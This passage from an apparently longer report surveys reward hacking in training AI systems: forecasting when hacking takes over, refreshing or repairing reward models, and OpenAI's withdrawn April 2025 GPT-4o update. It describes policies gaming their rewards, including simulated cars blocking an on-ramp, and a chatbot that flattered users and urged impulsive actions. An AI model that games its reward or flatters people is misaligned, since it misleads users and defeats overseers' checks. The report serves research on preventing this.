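Deng and colleagues also used the predictions to choose four orders for the training problems. In real training, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems or making more attempts per problem tended to make this happen sooner. The initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor by itself.

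SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector for the hack, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has identified. The tests covered only small models and two known loopholes, and most of the evidence came from one of the loopholes. A team might be able to adapt the method to a known weakness of a preference model, such as rewarding flattery, but Deng and colleagues didn't try this.

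It may also take more computation than it first appears. The ten reference runs took about 133 hours of processor time, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. But estimating the starting probabilities took 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about as many attempts as 17 of the study's average training runs produced. The paper doesn't separately report how much computation this step took, though a team comparing many recipes would need to do it only once.

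### Refreshing the reward model

A team can use a prediction to decide when to stop, but to train further it needs a reward model that is accurate on the policy's new behaviour. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers chat with the latest policies and choose between their replies. Roughly once a week, the researchers trained new reward models and policies on the enlarged data.

To check that the gains didn't come merely from having more data, they compared two policies trained for helpfulness. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies. The other's learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly between replies from early models, replies selected by an early reward model, and replies from the weekly updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

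New labels become less informative as the policy improves. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of pairs from the early models but only 67% of pairs from the updated policies. Meta had the same difficulty with *Llama 2* (2023). It collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the share of pairs that annotators found nearly equal rose sharply over time.

If 75% of people prefer one response, about 12 votes are enough for a 95% interval that excludes an even split, but if only 55% prefer it, it takes about 380. Reward models pool evidence from similar pairs, so they don't need that many votes on each pair, but close comparisons still require far more labels than clear ones.

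In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested whether repeatedly refreshing the reward model eliminates reward hacking. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they used a large gold reward model to label the latest policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a small reward model on the labels, and trained a policy on the small model's scores.

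After the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and true reward narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third. Some hacking remained after the fourth round with every method tested.

The two choices that worked best were training each new reward model on the preference data from every round so far and restarting each policy from the original reference policy. Much of the advantage of using every round's data probably came from having more of it, because sampling from all the rounds while keeping the amount of data constant did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy hacked the reward again in the second round and never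 recovered.

Meta did the reverse when training Llama 3 to handle images, keeping only recent batches of preferences and dropping those too far from the current policy (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The two results needn't conflict. Meta used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy itself on old preference pairs, whereas a policy that restarts from the reference may pass through the behaviour those pairs cover.

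Wolf and colleagues' setting was also unusually favourable because the gold model's scoring stayed fixed, whereas human raters can tire, change their standards or be persuaded by a policy's outputs.

### Repairing a reward instead of relearning it

If developers already have a reward that is mostly right, they can learn only the correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, from October 2025, uses

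repaired reward = original reward + g,

where g is a small network that learns from preferences. In each round, the method trains a policy on the repaired reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy. In the traffic simulation, the original reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The policy learns to have its self-driving cars block the on-ramp, so that slower traffic can't join the motorway.

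Suppose the original reward gives the blocked ramp 10 points and ordinary driving 6, but people prefer ordinary driving. The correction could raise the 6 or lower the 10. Raising the 6 would also reward whatever the reference policy does badly, so the training loss favours lowering the 10 by penalising any change to the preferred behaviour's score. Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the loss penalises changes to both scores. These penalties fade over the rounds, in case the original reward was too low somewhere.

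The researchers compared repair with learning a reward from scratch in four simulations (traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and a simple gardening game). After two updates, repair performed much better in three and equally well in traffic. Within the number of preferences tested, it matched or beat every alternative in all four. Some of the other methods eventually caught up, but their results often fluctuated as they received more preferences, so a team that can't observe the true reward wouldn't know which version to keep.

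This is good evidence that a roughly correct reward is worth keeping, at least in these simulations. But each result averages only three runs, and the preferences came from the true reward plus simulated noise, not from people. None of the tasks involved a language model, whose responses are much harder to compare systematically with a reference policy's.

### Labels, delay and influence

Any correction based on fresh labels slows training. Meta, for example, released eight versions of its character chatbot in about nine months and tested each on users for a week. Penalties that evolve during training avoid the wait for labels, but they depend on a language model to detect faults.

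Refreshing the reward model also brings back a mild form of rigging, because the policy's own responses shape its next reward. If annotators mistake a reassuring tone for quality, they will favour it in their labels. Consistent written guidelines for annotators offer some protection. Testing each new reward model on a fixed set of older pairs with carefully checked labels also helps, although that set can't cover new behaviour.

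Users follow no guidelines, so their reactions are riskier as a reward. Nie and colleagues tried to predict several reactions, including emoji responses and whether a user would reply within ten minutes. The data were noisy, and the researchers used only two of the predictions, to select training examples. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

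OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This can happen when only the weights change and both signals stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than an honest one, and the reward from user ratings scores it 1.5 points higher. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, the flattering reply scores 0.5 points lower overall, but with equal weights it scores 0.25 points higher. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the changes, so how much the user ratings contributed is unknown.

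Before release, offline evaluations of the update were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour wasn't acceptable and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

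OpenAI said that its offline tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, that none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it, and that its user tests lacked the right signals. It also admitted giving too little weight to the testers' doubts. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release.

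Using the combined reward to score pairs of responses that differed only in flattery might well have exposed the problem before training. Testing each change separately could miss it, and OpenAI said the changes had looked beneficial individually. More user testing of the same kind would probably not have helped, because users' approval was both part of the reward and part of the evidence that the update was good.
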